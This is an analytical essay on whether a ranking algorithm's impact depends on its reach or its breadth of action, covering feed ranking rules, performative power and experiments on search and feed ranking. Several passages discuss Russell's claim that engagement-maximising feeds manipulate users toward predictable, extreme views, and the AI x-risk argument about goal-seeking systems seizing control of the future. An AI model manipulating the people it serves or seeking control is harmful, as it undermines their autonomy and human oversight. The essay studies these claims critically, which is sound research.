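# Does an algorithm's impact depend on how many people it reaches or on how many things it can do?

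## The claim that narrow systems can do little, and the reply from scale

A recommender system is software that helps people choose among more items than they could ever look through, usually by cutting the choice down to a short list. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, treat the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples. Each decision such a system makes is small, such as placing one video above another, but it makes them for billions of people, many times a day. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how much this scale matters. Some think a system that can do so few things cannot do much damage. Others think the number of people it affects matters more than the number of things it can do.

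### How a ranked feed works

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* roughly divides social media companies' algorithms into those that process content and those that propagate it by helping determine who sees it. The ranked feed, a list of posts or videos ordered for each user, comes from a propagation algorithm.

When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from friends, accounts she follows and, often, strangers. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely she is to click, comment, share or keep watching. A formula called the ranking rule combines those predictions into one score, and the software sorts the candidates by score. The top of the list becomes her slate, the ordered set of items she sees at one time.

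Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the ranking rule is

score = 1 × P(click) + 10 × P(comment)

and there are three candidates. A friend's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. An angry political post has chances of 20% and 5% and scores 0.70. A news report, at 25% and 1%, scores 0.35. The angry post goes on top. Now an engineer lowers the weight on comments from 10 to 2. The photo scores 0.34, the angry post 0.30, the news report 0.27, and the photo moves into first place. The engineer has changed one number, and the change applies to every user of the service at once.

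In the last step, feedback, the company logs what the user does with her slate and uses the logs in later predictions. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* describes how the feed gradually fills with the types of content she has already engaged with. Lamerton adds the standard caution that engagement is only a proxy for preference. A person may comment on a post because she hates it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of X, formerly Twitter, which found that the ranking treated outrage as interest and served more of the content that provoked it.

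Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines an agent in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) as anything that acts on the basis of what it has perceived. His simplest example is a thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches a heater on or off. Those two outputs are its action space, the set of outputs a system can choose from. Russell also counts "displaying things on a screen" as an action, alongside steering a car or firing a shell from a tank.

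By that standard a feed has an enormous action space, since every possible slate for every user is a separate option. But the options are all of one kind, because the system can only place a post higher or lower, or leave it out. It cannot phone anyone, move money or write the post itself. Breadth is the number of different kinds of action in an action space, regardless of how many options there are, and the feed is not far ahead of the thermostat in breadth. Reach is the number of people a deployed system acts on, and how often it does so. A thermostat acts on one household, while a large feed acts on billions of people.

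### The corporation argument and the narrow-action explanation

The dispute about narrow systems is part of a larger one about whether advanced AI threatens human survival. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lays out the usual argument for the threat in three steps. First, any given superhuman AI system is likely to pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, because nobody knows how to specify good goals or instil them. Third, a set of such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power.

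Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, then runs the same argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still holds. Corporations pursue goals. A company that cares only about revenue may gain a lot of influence before the harm becomes blatant. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society wants it to have, and corporations can do things far beyond the ability of any one person. If the argument were sound as it stands, it would show that corporations are likely to ruin the future. People do not generally believe that, although they see plenty wrong with corporations, so something is missing from the argument.

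She anticipates the reply that corporations do not destroy the world because they consist of human beings, who might rein them in somewhat, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Any of these explanations may be right, she says, but then the original argument has to include the relevant feature, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations. She guesses that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that nobody has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

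The reply about human beings is that employees moderate what a company does in pursuit of profit. They have consciences and can go to prison, and they refuse instructions, leak documents and quit. A defender of Grace's argument can answer with the algorithms that rank posts in feeds. These algorithms optimize a metric, no human being checks each selection of posts before it goes out, and they have run like this for years without ending civilization. If human moderation were the only thing preventing goal-directed systems from causing a catastrophe, the feeds should have caused one.

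The narrow-action explanation addresses this difficulty by holding that feeds have caused no catastrophe because they can do so few things. A corporation can do many things, but humans restrain it. A feed is under little restraint but can do very few things. An advanced AI system might be able to do many things without being restrained, which would make it dangerous.

Grace does not make this argument, which seems to be more a background assumption than a position with a named defender. The nearest statement comes from Linch, a commenter on Grimes's (2020) Effective Altruism Forum post *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* Linch points out that artificial general intelligence can, by construction, do everything a recommender system can do, and presumably other things as well, so the case for its being an existential threat cannot be weaker than the case for recommenders. This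 is sound, because adding options to a set cannot make its worst option milder. But it shows only that the broader system has at least as much potential for harm, and the narrow-action explanation also needs a limit on how much harm the narrower system can do.

The argument has two further weaknesses. First, a lack of breadth is only one possible reason why there has been no catastrophe. The effect on each person may be slight, or the algorithms may be poor at anything that requires planning. Second, the premise about moderation is doubtful, because humans work on the ranking rule even though they don't handle each slate. Vendrov and Nixon describe thousands of engineers working to push the metrics up, and those engineers could push up something else if their employer wished. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*,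 Russell took up the description of corporations themselves as profit-maximising algorithms and said it is silly to blame them, since people wrote the rules.

"So few things" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to kinds of action or to individual options. In the same forum discussion, a commenter called ofer counts options. He lists reasons to find feed algorithms more worrying than most AI applications, including their "very rich real-world action space", and gives the example of showing some post to some user, who can be any of three billion people. Someone who says that a feed can do only one thing is counting kinds. Both descriptions are true of the same system, and much of the disagreement goes away once each side says which it means.

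Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Grace in a tweet. On corporations, he gives the reply about intelligence, that humans cannot stack into superintelligent ones. Earlier in her essay, Grace suggests that many useful AI systems will be what she calls weak pseudo-agents. These make some outcome more likely within a familiar setting, for example by tidying a house or running somebody's social media presence, without searching for strange new ways to achieve it. Soares replies that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". In context, he presumably means that they will not decide whether humanity survives, because other, more capable systems will.

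A system could be irrelevant to the survival of humanity and still change how a billion people spend their evenings, so this does not show that feeds have little impact. It is also not clear that a feed is a non-optimizer. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6* argues that feed ranking has an "optimization nature" even where the code consists of hand-written rules, because companies test variants against each other and keep the one that improves the metric. On that view, the optimizer is the whole process of testing and selection, including the company.

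### The reply from scale

Russell starts from the observation that a system does not have to be clever to matter. In *Human Compatible* (2019; passage reproduced in Murray, *Algorithms That Change Us*), he writes that content-selection algorithms are not particularly intelligent but can affect the entire world because they directly influence billions of people. He later said in his BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history has had (New Statesman, 2021). He also told the Guardian that a machine need not surpass humans at everything to pose a serious risk (Davis, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, 2021).

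In the World Economic Forum interview, he estimates that billions of people engage with social media hundreds of times a day, which gives trillions of events a week. The arithmetic is right, since three billion people at a hundred events a day make 2.1 trillion in seven days. Each event is a small nudge, but he says that hundreds of nudges a day, repeated over many days, can change a person's beliefs and preferences a great deal.

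An algorithm that maximises clicks can either find items that users already like to click on or change the users to make their clicks easier to predict. Russell holds that the algorithms have learned to change users, and that this pushes people toward political extremes because those with extreme views tend to be more predictable. In *Human Compatible*, he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

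This second strand is much weaker than the first. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that present ones do. zdgroff argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in the noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they want to click on today. A commenter, reallyeli, offers the simpler hypothesis that people click on extreme content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks supplies it, which starts a self-reinforcing cycle. The two hypotheses predict the same feed most of the time. To separate them, reallyeli proposes giving the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that leaves those who do more polarised.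 Picking the second would make sense only under Russell's mechanism.

Another participant, Flodorner, offers evidence for Russell's side. Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, a method that takes later rewards into account, whereas a simpler one would have optimized only for the next click. Such a system at least has an incentive to change its users, if its inputs track their preferences. Flodorner concedes that the published account doesn't show whether the simpler method would have done as well.

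Russell is more careful in 2022 than in the book. Asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he says that nobody outside the companies knows, because the companies hold the data. He attributes the claim that algorithms manipulate people to "the mathematical models that we've built". He was part of a Berkeley-led team whose study, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, found that certain recommender systems shape preferences in potentially harmful ways. Such results show that manipulation can help an algorithm meet its objective, but how much of it occurs in deployed feeds is an empirical question.

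The argument from scale holds even if the mechanism turns out to be wrong, because it requires only some effect per person, from whatever cause, and a very large number of people. Vendrov and Nixon make the argument in this form, with numbers. Facebook users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. They use 2.4 billion hours a day as an order-of-magnitude estimate, though the three figures add up to slightly over 2.1 billion. That is equivalent to 100 million people watching or scrolling at any moment, or 100 million years of user time each year. If this time were 1% worse than it would be with recommenders that served users' own values, the annual loss would be a million quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year lived in full health.

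For someone who spends an hour a day on these services, 1% is 36 seconds, which nobody would notice. The total is large only because this loss is multiplied across many users, and it is only as reliable as the 1%, which Vendrov and Nixon assumed rather than measured. They say the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. At the upper end, the loss would equal the full value of the time people spend on the services, which makes sense only if the damage extends to the rest of their lives.

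### Large, harmful, catastrophic

People who argue about feeds tend to switch between claiming that the impact is large, that it is harmful, and that it is catastrophic, though each claim needs different evidence.

The size of a system's impact depends on its reach and its per-person effect, which is the average change it causes in one person compared with a stated alternative. Neither measures whether the change is for the better. A feed that got hundreds of millions of people to read slightly more news would have a large impact, whether or not that change was welcome.

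A claim of harm says that people are worse off than they would be under some alternative. Vendrov and Nixon compare existing recommenders with better ones, so people could lose the million years they describe and still be better off with today's feeds than with none. Their essay opened with a list of side effects, including damaged relationships and political radicalization. Although the hours of use were unchanged, they added a note in October 2021, after a reader's objection, conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems is "quite weak and speculative".

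Existential risk is a different standard of harm. Grimes's discussion uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth prematurely or to do drastic and permanent damage to its potential. Pablo Stafforini, answering Grimes, calls many of the effects that critics attribute to social media terrible and avoids the services partly for that reason, but he sees no existential threat in them. He asks for a concrete mechanism, which seems the right demand. A loss of a million healthy years, repeated every year, would be among the larger harms in the world, but it need not be permanent, because a company could in principle end it by changing its ranking rule. Even Vendrov and Nixon borrow an estimate of three billion quality-adjusted life years annually for the problem of aligning general AI, three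 thousand times their figure for recommenders.

So showing that feeds have a huge impact would do little to settle whether they could cause a catastrophe. That conclusion needs a further step, and there are at least two candidates. One draws on Russell's observation that people whose views have shifted do not resent it, because they think their new views are correct and that they were deluded before. Harms are ordinarily corrected when the victims complain, so if Russell is right, that correction may fail and the shift might be hard to undo, though this does not show that it would be permanent.

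The other candidate treats feeds as a risk factor, meaning that they make catastrophes from other sources more likely. Lê Nguyên Hoang, who borrows the term from the philosopher Toby Ord, argues in reply to Grimes that the response to a deadly pandemic suffers if everybody is following a political scandal, and that recommender systems draw billions of people's attention away from the most pressing problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distracted public raised the chance of a disastrous response from 10% to 11%. The feed would be responsible for that extra percentage point even though it didn't cause the pandemic. This is the most plausible route from a narrow system to a catastrophic outcome, but also the hardest to measure, because it requires evidence of both how much attention feeds divert and what people would otherwise have done with it.

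The reasoning also fails in reverse, because the fact that feeds have caused no catastrophe is not evidence that their impact is small. People who use the narrow-action explanation casually make this mistake. It may well explain why the worst has not happened, but it doesn't show how much impact feeds have had.

The best way to judge a particular system is to start with its outputs, recording both how many options it has and how many kinds. The next step is to measure its effect per person against a named alternative, such as a chronological feed. Performative power, which measures the largest average change a firm could cause by choosing among its algorithmic actions, belongs in this step. Reach comes last, as a multiplier, so a system with no effect per person has no total effect even if it has three billion users. The most common mistake is to start with reach, because the number of users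 is the easiest figure to find and the most impressive.

Multiplying an algorithm's average effect per person by the number of people it reaches gives a total that can mislead. One should therefore ask next whether the outcome has a threshold, as an election does, so that a small shift can decide the result. The next questions are whether many people or institutions depend on the same system, so that its errors affect all of them at once, and then what writers, advertisers and politicians do differently because the system exists. In each case, one should ask separately whether the change is for the worse and whether anyone could reverse it. The comparison with much broader systems, such as autonomous agents that can run code and spend money, should come last, because starting with it invites the conclusion that the feed is harmless because something else is more dangerous.

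## Counting the options and measuring what they can change

The number of options a feed has depends on what counts as an option. An option could be a post for a single place on the screen, a slate of posts for one user, a set of slates for all users at once, or a setting of the ranking rule. For the same system, the count ranges from a few hundred to a number with about 27 billion digits.

### Four counts of one feed

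According to Meta's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), Facebook's ranking system starts with more than 1,000 posts for each of billions of users, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500 before more powerful models score them. The number was still about 500 in June 2026, when Meta updated *Facebook Feed AI system*, its public description of how the ranking works.

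Suppose a feed has 500 candidate posts for a user and ten places to fill. Any single place has 500 options. We can express this number in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one post out of 500 takes about nine questions, because halving 500 nine times leaves roughly one.

For a whole slate, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, give the number of options as

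(n choose k) × k!

where n is the number of candidates and k the number of places. The first factor is the number of different sets of k posts, and the second is the number of orders in which the system could show each set. With n = 500 and k = 10, this comes to 500 × 499 × … × 491, or about 8.9 × 10^26 slates, which is 89.5 bits. If the order made no difference to users, the second factor would drop out and leave 2.5 × 10^20 slates, or 67.7 bits. About a quarter of the bits therefore come from rearranging the same ten posts.

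The system can choose each user's slate separately, so the numbers of possible slates multiply across users and the bits add up. For a billion users, the total is 89.5 billion bits, or about 11 gigabytes just to record who gets which slate. This count best fits ofer's description of feeds.

Engineers set the ranking rule and the software works out the slates, so nobody at the company makes 89.5 billion bits' worth of decisions. If the rule has ten weights and each weight has ten possible settings, the engineers have 10^10 options, or 33 bits. For given posts and predictions, each option produces one slate for each user, so the engineers can bring about at most ten billion of the combinations of slates that a billion people could receive. Many of those ten billion are duplicates, since doubling every weight leaves the order of the posts unchanged. The count also depends on how finely one divides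 the settings. With a hundred settings per weight instead of ten, it rises to 66 bits, but the engineers can do little that they could not do before.

| What counts as one option | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A post for one place | 500 | 9.0 |
| A slate of ten for one user | 8.9 × 10^26 | 89.5 |
| Slates for a billion users together | (8.9 × 10^26)^1,000,000,000 | 89.5 billion |
| A ranking rule with ten weights of ten settings | 10^10 | 33.2 |

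X's rule is a useful real example because the company has published it. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the code released in August 2026 includes the parameters that weigh different signals. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, dates the working weights to 13 August and notes that copying a link counts for 40 times as much as a like. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which rests on one person's AI-assisted reading of the code, lists about sixty predicted actions, each with its own weight, such as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. At ten settings each, sixty weights would give 10^60 options, or 199 bits. The slates are also larger than in the example above, with 35 posts shown from a few thousand candidates. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the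 slate formula gives 404 bits.

In one documented choice among these options, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow her back. If such a post has a 4% chance of a reply, the increase adds 15 × 0.04 = 0.6 points to its score, which is more than the post would get from a like if the viewer were certain to like it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms frequently adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already changed its published file once since releasing the code in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in 2023 a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes in 2023, compared with ten in 2026.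 The comparison is loose because the models that predict likes and replies may also have changed.

### Why the counts do not settle the dispute

Neither figure is much evidence of how powerful feeds are, even though 8.9 × 10^26 seems to suggest that they are powerful and 33 bits seems to suggest that they are limited.

Most slates have nearly the same effect as many others. Swapping the posts in ninth and tenth place counts as a different option, but the user may never scroll that far. The 500 candidates will also include many posts that are interchangeable for her, such as five photographs of the same football match.

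The work of Ie and colleagues shows how far the count can exceed what matters. They wanted YouTube's recommender to take account of a user's engagement over a longer period instead of only her next click, and the number of slates stood in their way. No system could try every slate on a user even once. Their solution rests on two assumptions, that a user picks at most one item from a slate, and that what happens afterwards depends only on the item she picked. It follows that

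value of a slate = sum over its items of (chance that she picks the item × long-term value if she does)

Suppose a slate holds two videos. A user has a 40% chance of picking the first, which would lead to 10 minutes of viewing in the long run, and a 20% chance of picking the second, which would lead to 30. If picking nothing counts as zero, the slate is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes. With this method, the recommender needs only 500 values, one per item, and a model of how people choose, instead of a separate value for each of 8.9 × 10^26 slates. Ie and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best slate this way in a reasonable time. In live tests on YouTube, their method increased engagement compared with a recommender based only on the immediate response.

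The assumptions ignore any effect of headlines that a user sees but does not click, and the version of the method that finds the exact best slate also ignores the order of the items. Even so, the method improved a real product while treating the huge action space as 500 numbers and a choice model.

Showing any of these slates is also the same kind of act, so each of the counts above is consistent with the narrow-action explanation.

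A small number of options is also a poor guide to impact. A switch with two positions offers one bit of choice whether it controls a bedside lamp or a city's electricity supply, so judging its impact requires looking at what it is connected to.

### Posts that nobody has written yet

A ranker can show only what someone has made. If nobody has written the post that would change a reader's mind, the ranker cannot show it to her, whatever its weights are.

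Feeds of AI-generated material loosen this limit. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched its Sora app, which had a similar feed. When users request the videos, the ranker can still choose only from what people have requested, but it has more to choose from because making a video takes so little effort. The limit loosens much further if the company's system makes a video or post for one viewer, using the same predictions it uses for ranking.

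Counting options barely captures the difference between a system that only places posts and one that can also write them. Suppose a generator adds 500 posts to a user's original 500. The number of possible slates grows about a thousandfold, which adds only ten bits, from 89.5 to 99.6. Adding 500 holiday photographs instead would add the same number of bits. The ability to write posts increases the system's breadth by one kind of action. Whether it also increases the system's effect on people depends on how the best generated post compares with the best one a person has already written. For a popular subject, with millions of posts to choose from, the gain may be small. It could be larger where the most effective message would have to mention one person's own circumstances, since nobody would have had a reason to write it.

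### Performative power

What matters, then, is how much the options can change, and this needs a different kind of measure. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose one. They designed it for competition law, because regulators find it hard to say which market a digital platform belongs to, let alone how competitive that market is. Their measure avoids the problem by asking how much a firm can change the people who use its system. They define performative power, P, as

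P = sup over f in F of [ (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ] ]

U is the set of people the system acts on, u is one of them, and |U| is the number of people in U. z(u) is some measurable fact about that person as things stand, such as the number of minutes she spends on political videos each week. F is the set of actions the firm could take at a given moment, such as the ranking rules it could deploy, and f is one of those actions. z_f(u) is what z(u) would be if the firm took action f.

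The remaining symbols combine these facts into a single number. "dist" is the distance between the two values, which for minutes is the difference without its sign. E is the expected value, an average over chance, since a person might watch more in one week than in another under the same rule. The sum divided by |U| is the average over everyone. "sup" (supremum) is the largest average that any action in F can produce, or the value that the averages approach if no single action reaches it.

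In an invented example, three viewers now watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a week. Under rule A they would watch 12, 20 and 31 minutes, which are changes of 2, 0 and 1 and average 1 minute. Under rule B they would watch 5, 25 and 30 minutes, which are changes of 5, 5 and 0 and average about 3.3 minutes. If A and B are the firm's only alternatives, its performative power is the larger average, 3.3 minutes. Average viewing under rule B is still 20 minutes, so an analyst who compared only the averages before and after would conclude that the rule did nothing.

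The result depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. Hardt and colleagues note that U could instead be the video creators, with z recording the length or subject of their videos. A platform might have a lot of power over which subjects its creators choose but very little over its viewers' politics.

Because the definition takes the largest average change, adding options raises performative power only if a new option has a larger average than every old one. Suppose the firm in the example adds a rule C with an average change of 2 minutes. Its performative power stays at 3.3, and would stay there even if the firm added ten billion such rules. As Linch's argument implies, adding options can never lower performative power. But a system with 10^26 options may have no more power than a system with two, if the two include the most effective option.

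The definition does not depend on reach, because it divides the sum by |U|. The total effect is the average multiplied by the number of people. Suppose that system A has a billion users and two options, its current ranking rule and one alternative. Switching to the alternative would change each user's weekly news reading by half a minute on average. System B has a thousand users and can choose among 10^26 options, the best of which would change their weekly reading by an hour.

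System B has 120 times the performative power of system A, but A changes total reading time by 500 million minutes a week and B by 60,000, so A's effect is more than 8,000 times as large. B could not catch up by finding a better option, because it would have to change each user's reading by 500,000 minutes a week, and a week has only 10,080 minutes.

The comparison favours system A partly because it measures both systems in minutes of reading. If B could also empty its users' bank accounts, minutes would be the wrong unit, and the number of kinds of action would matter. Adding up minutes also treats half a minute for each of 120 people as equal to an hour for one person. That may be reasonable for reading news but not for sleep.

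### When a firm gains from changing people

Performative power also bears on Russell's claim that feeds change their users to make them easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing a predictive model. A firm can learn from the data it has, which means taking people as they are. Or it can choose the model that will do best once people have reacted to it, which may mean steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that

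loss from learning only ≤ lowest achievable loss + 4 × L × P

The loss is the firm's average prediction error after people have responded to the model, and L is the rate at which the error can change as the data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering could reduce the firm's loss by at most 0.04, so the firm might as well stick to ordinary prediction.

The theorem shows that zdgroff's doubt about the size of the gain is justified wherever performative power is low. It doesn't show that Russell is right wherever performative power is high, because it gives only an upper limit on the gain. A firm could have the power to steer people but gain nothing by using it.

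### Personalization, outside options and competition

Hardt and colleagues use a simplified model to study what makes performative power larger or smaller. In the model, a firm accepts or rejects participants, who can change themselves, at some cost, to be accepted. For example, the participants could be creators who want a platform to recommend their videos. Let γ be what a recommendation is worth to a creator and β what she could get elsewhere. The surplus, Δγ, is the difference between them, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. A rational creator will spend at most Δγ on changing her videos.

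If a recommendation is worth $100 a month to a creator and the best alternative is worth $70, she will accept changes that cost her at most $30. If the alternative improves to $90, the limit falls to $10. In general, performative power can be at most 2 × L × Δγ, where L is now the most that the measured features can change per dollar of cost. The factor of 2 is there because a creator may already have gone as far as she is willing in one direction, and a new rule could lead her to go equally far in the other. When the surplus Δγ is zero, the firm has no performative power, even if it has a monopoly.

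Additional options do matter when they allow personalization, because a set of individual standards can achieve more than the best common standard. Under a single standard, only creators slightly below it have a reason to change. Those above it are accepted anyway, and those far below it would have to change more than they are willing to. A firm that can set a separate standard for each person can demand the most that each is willing to do. Hardt and colleagues show that performative power then reaches the highest level that participants' willingness to change allows.

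Competition can reduce a firm's performative power to zero. In the model, two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, everyone goes to whichever offers the better deal, and neither firm will adopt a rule that makes it a loss. The firms undercut each other until both have the lowest standard they can set without making a loss. Neither can then go lower, and a firm that raised its standard would lose its participants to the other, so neither has any performative power. This result requires the firms to compete. In a related model with many firms, Hardt and colleagues find that firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly.

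Real feeds don't come close to meeting these conditions. A person whose friends all use one service does not regard another as a perfect substitute, and somebody scrolling in bed is not weighing costs against a surplus. Hardt and colleagues mention that traditional measures of market power miss features of digital markets such as users' tendency to stay with one service and their vulnerability to addiction. The theorems are probably best read as showing whether each factor raises or lowers a platform's power. They suggest, for example, that a rule making it easy to move one's contacts to another service would reduce a platform's power over its users, but they don't show by how much.

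### Moving a search result down one place

Nobody can measure performative power exactly, since that would mean trying every action in F. But a single experiment gives a lower bound, because the largest effect must be at least as large as the effect of any action tried.

Hardt and colleagues' first example is advertisements on search pages. They use a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that an advertisement in first place received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have in second place. The average in second place was 0.0233, so the better position raised the click rate by about 21%. To turn this into a bound on the firm's power, Hardt and colleagues have to assume that what one person sees does not affect what another person clicks on. This seems reasonable for advertisements on a search page, but less so for a feed, where people pass posts on to each other.

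The companies are best placed to run such experiments, and they run many. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes these experiments as typically undisclosed and impossible to reproduce, and collaborations with outside academics as rare and selective. Some researchers get around this with browser extensions, which change how a website looks on the user's own screen without the company's help.

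In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used an extension of this kind to measure the performative power of search engines. Participants installed it in their Chrome browsers and searched as usual. Each time someone entered a query on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results for about 40 milliseconds and assigned the query at random to one of several arrangements. Of the seven arrangements used on Google, one left the page unchanged, three swapped two of the top three results, two hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and one combined hiding with a swap. Anyone who repeated a query saw the same arrangement again, so that they would not notice the results changing places. The extension recorded the position of each clicked link but not the query.

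Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded clicks from each participant's first four days, when knowing they were in a study might have changed their behavior, and clicks for which the extension could not reliably identify the parts of the page. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension moved it down to second. This is a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 42%. The top result lost 27 points, well over half of its clicks, when it moved down two places. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down to third.

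The quality of the results still mattered, though less than their position. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's original top result got more clicks there than the others did when the extension put them first.

The effects were larger when the page also contained advertisements or shopping boxes, the panels of products with pictures and prices. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved to second place on a page with both, compared with a page that had neither and kept the results in their usual order. This figure applies only to the 3.2% of queries for which Google would normally show a shopping box. With shopping boxes but no advertisements, the combined loss from the move and the boxes was 53%.

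These numbers are relevant to a competition case against Google. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for displaying Google's own shopping service prominently and moving rival services down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues roughly calculate what such a change could do to a rival. They suppose that 80% of the rival's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the rival is among the top two results. They take 66% as the share of clicks lost from first place, and reduce it by a fifth because the effect is smaller in second place, which gives about 53%. They conclude that Google could redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

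The experiment is also the clearest evidence against judging a system by the number of its options. A search engine that could only leave the top two results in place or swap them would have an action space of one bit, but its choice would still determine where 19 of every 100 clicks go, or 190 million out of a billion.

It is much less clear how those clicks affect the people who make them. A person who wants to know when a museum opens loses nothing if she finds the answer on a different website, though the company that runs the first website may lose a sale. The experiment did not measure what people came to believe or whether they were satisfied, and Hardt and colleagues warn that power and harm are distinct, so inferring one from the other takes further argument. Generalizing from search to feeds is also a large step, because someone who searches knows what she is looking for, while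 a user scrolling through a feed often doesn't.

The researchers approached participants personally, so the sample may not be typical of search users. It is somewhat reassuring that the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. The effect of position appears even stronger on Bing, but the Bing figures are based on only about 600 queries.

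A more basic limitation is that performative power is defined as the most a firm could change, starting from its present system, and firms do not usually do the most they could. Google could halve the traffic to the best answer for every query tomorrow, but people would soon notice that the results had got worse. The Commission's own experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the rearranged results were so much poorer. Because the definition starts from the present system, it also does not capture what a feed has already done to its users, for instance to their political attitudes. If a feed had already made its users as angry as it could, its measured power to make them angrier would be zero. Measuring its past effects requires comparing the feed with something else, such as the same posts in chronological order.

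## What experiments on ranked feeds have found

X lets people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, but comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of ranking, because they differ to begin with. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that American users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than those on the ranked feed. They were also more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news.

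### How to estimate an effect per person

Nobody can watch the same person spend the same summer with two different feeds. Researchers therefore let chance decide who gets which feed, and estimate an average:

per-person effect = average outcome with feed A − average outcome with feed B

Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything except the feed, including traits that nobody measured. Suppose 1,000 people with feed A rate their political opponents at 32 out of 100 on average, and 1,000 people with feed B rate them at 30. The estimated effect is 2 points. That average could mean that everyone became 2 points warmer, or that one person in ten became 20 points warmer and the rest stayed the same.

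Researchers have to decide what to randomize. A platform can move people to an entirely different feed, while outsiders often rely on a browser extension, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did for search results. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that in a feed experiment, the extension may work on every post or only on certain kinds, such as political ones. The choice of comparison feed matters just as much, because a trial that compares X's ranking with chronological order cannot show whether some other ranking would be better than both.

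An experiment's duration and outcome are harder to choose because some outcomes change faster than others. Anger may rise within minutes, while party loyalty may take years to shift. Several of the experiments below measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100.

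### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

The best-known null result comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between academics and Meta. The researchers assigned a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that put the newest post first for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, while a comparison group kept the default ranking.

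Guess and colleagues report that users given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Yet the researchers detected no change in polarization or other political attitudes.

Other experiments on Meta's platforms had similar results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists trials that limited reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, none of which changed polarization. These results are good evidence that a few months of a milder feed do not make people less polarized after years of using the standard one, but weaker evidence that the standard feed never affected them.

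In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized the comparison Guess and colleagues had made. After the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes, so for part of the experiment their comparison group was using an unusual version of the algorithm.

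Suppose, for example, that 4% of the posts in a chronological feed are untrustworthy, and that the ranked feed normally has the same share. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%, a trial held then would make ranking appear to protect people from misinformation, even though the emergency measures caused the drop.

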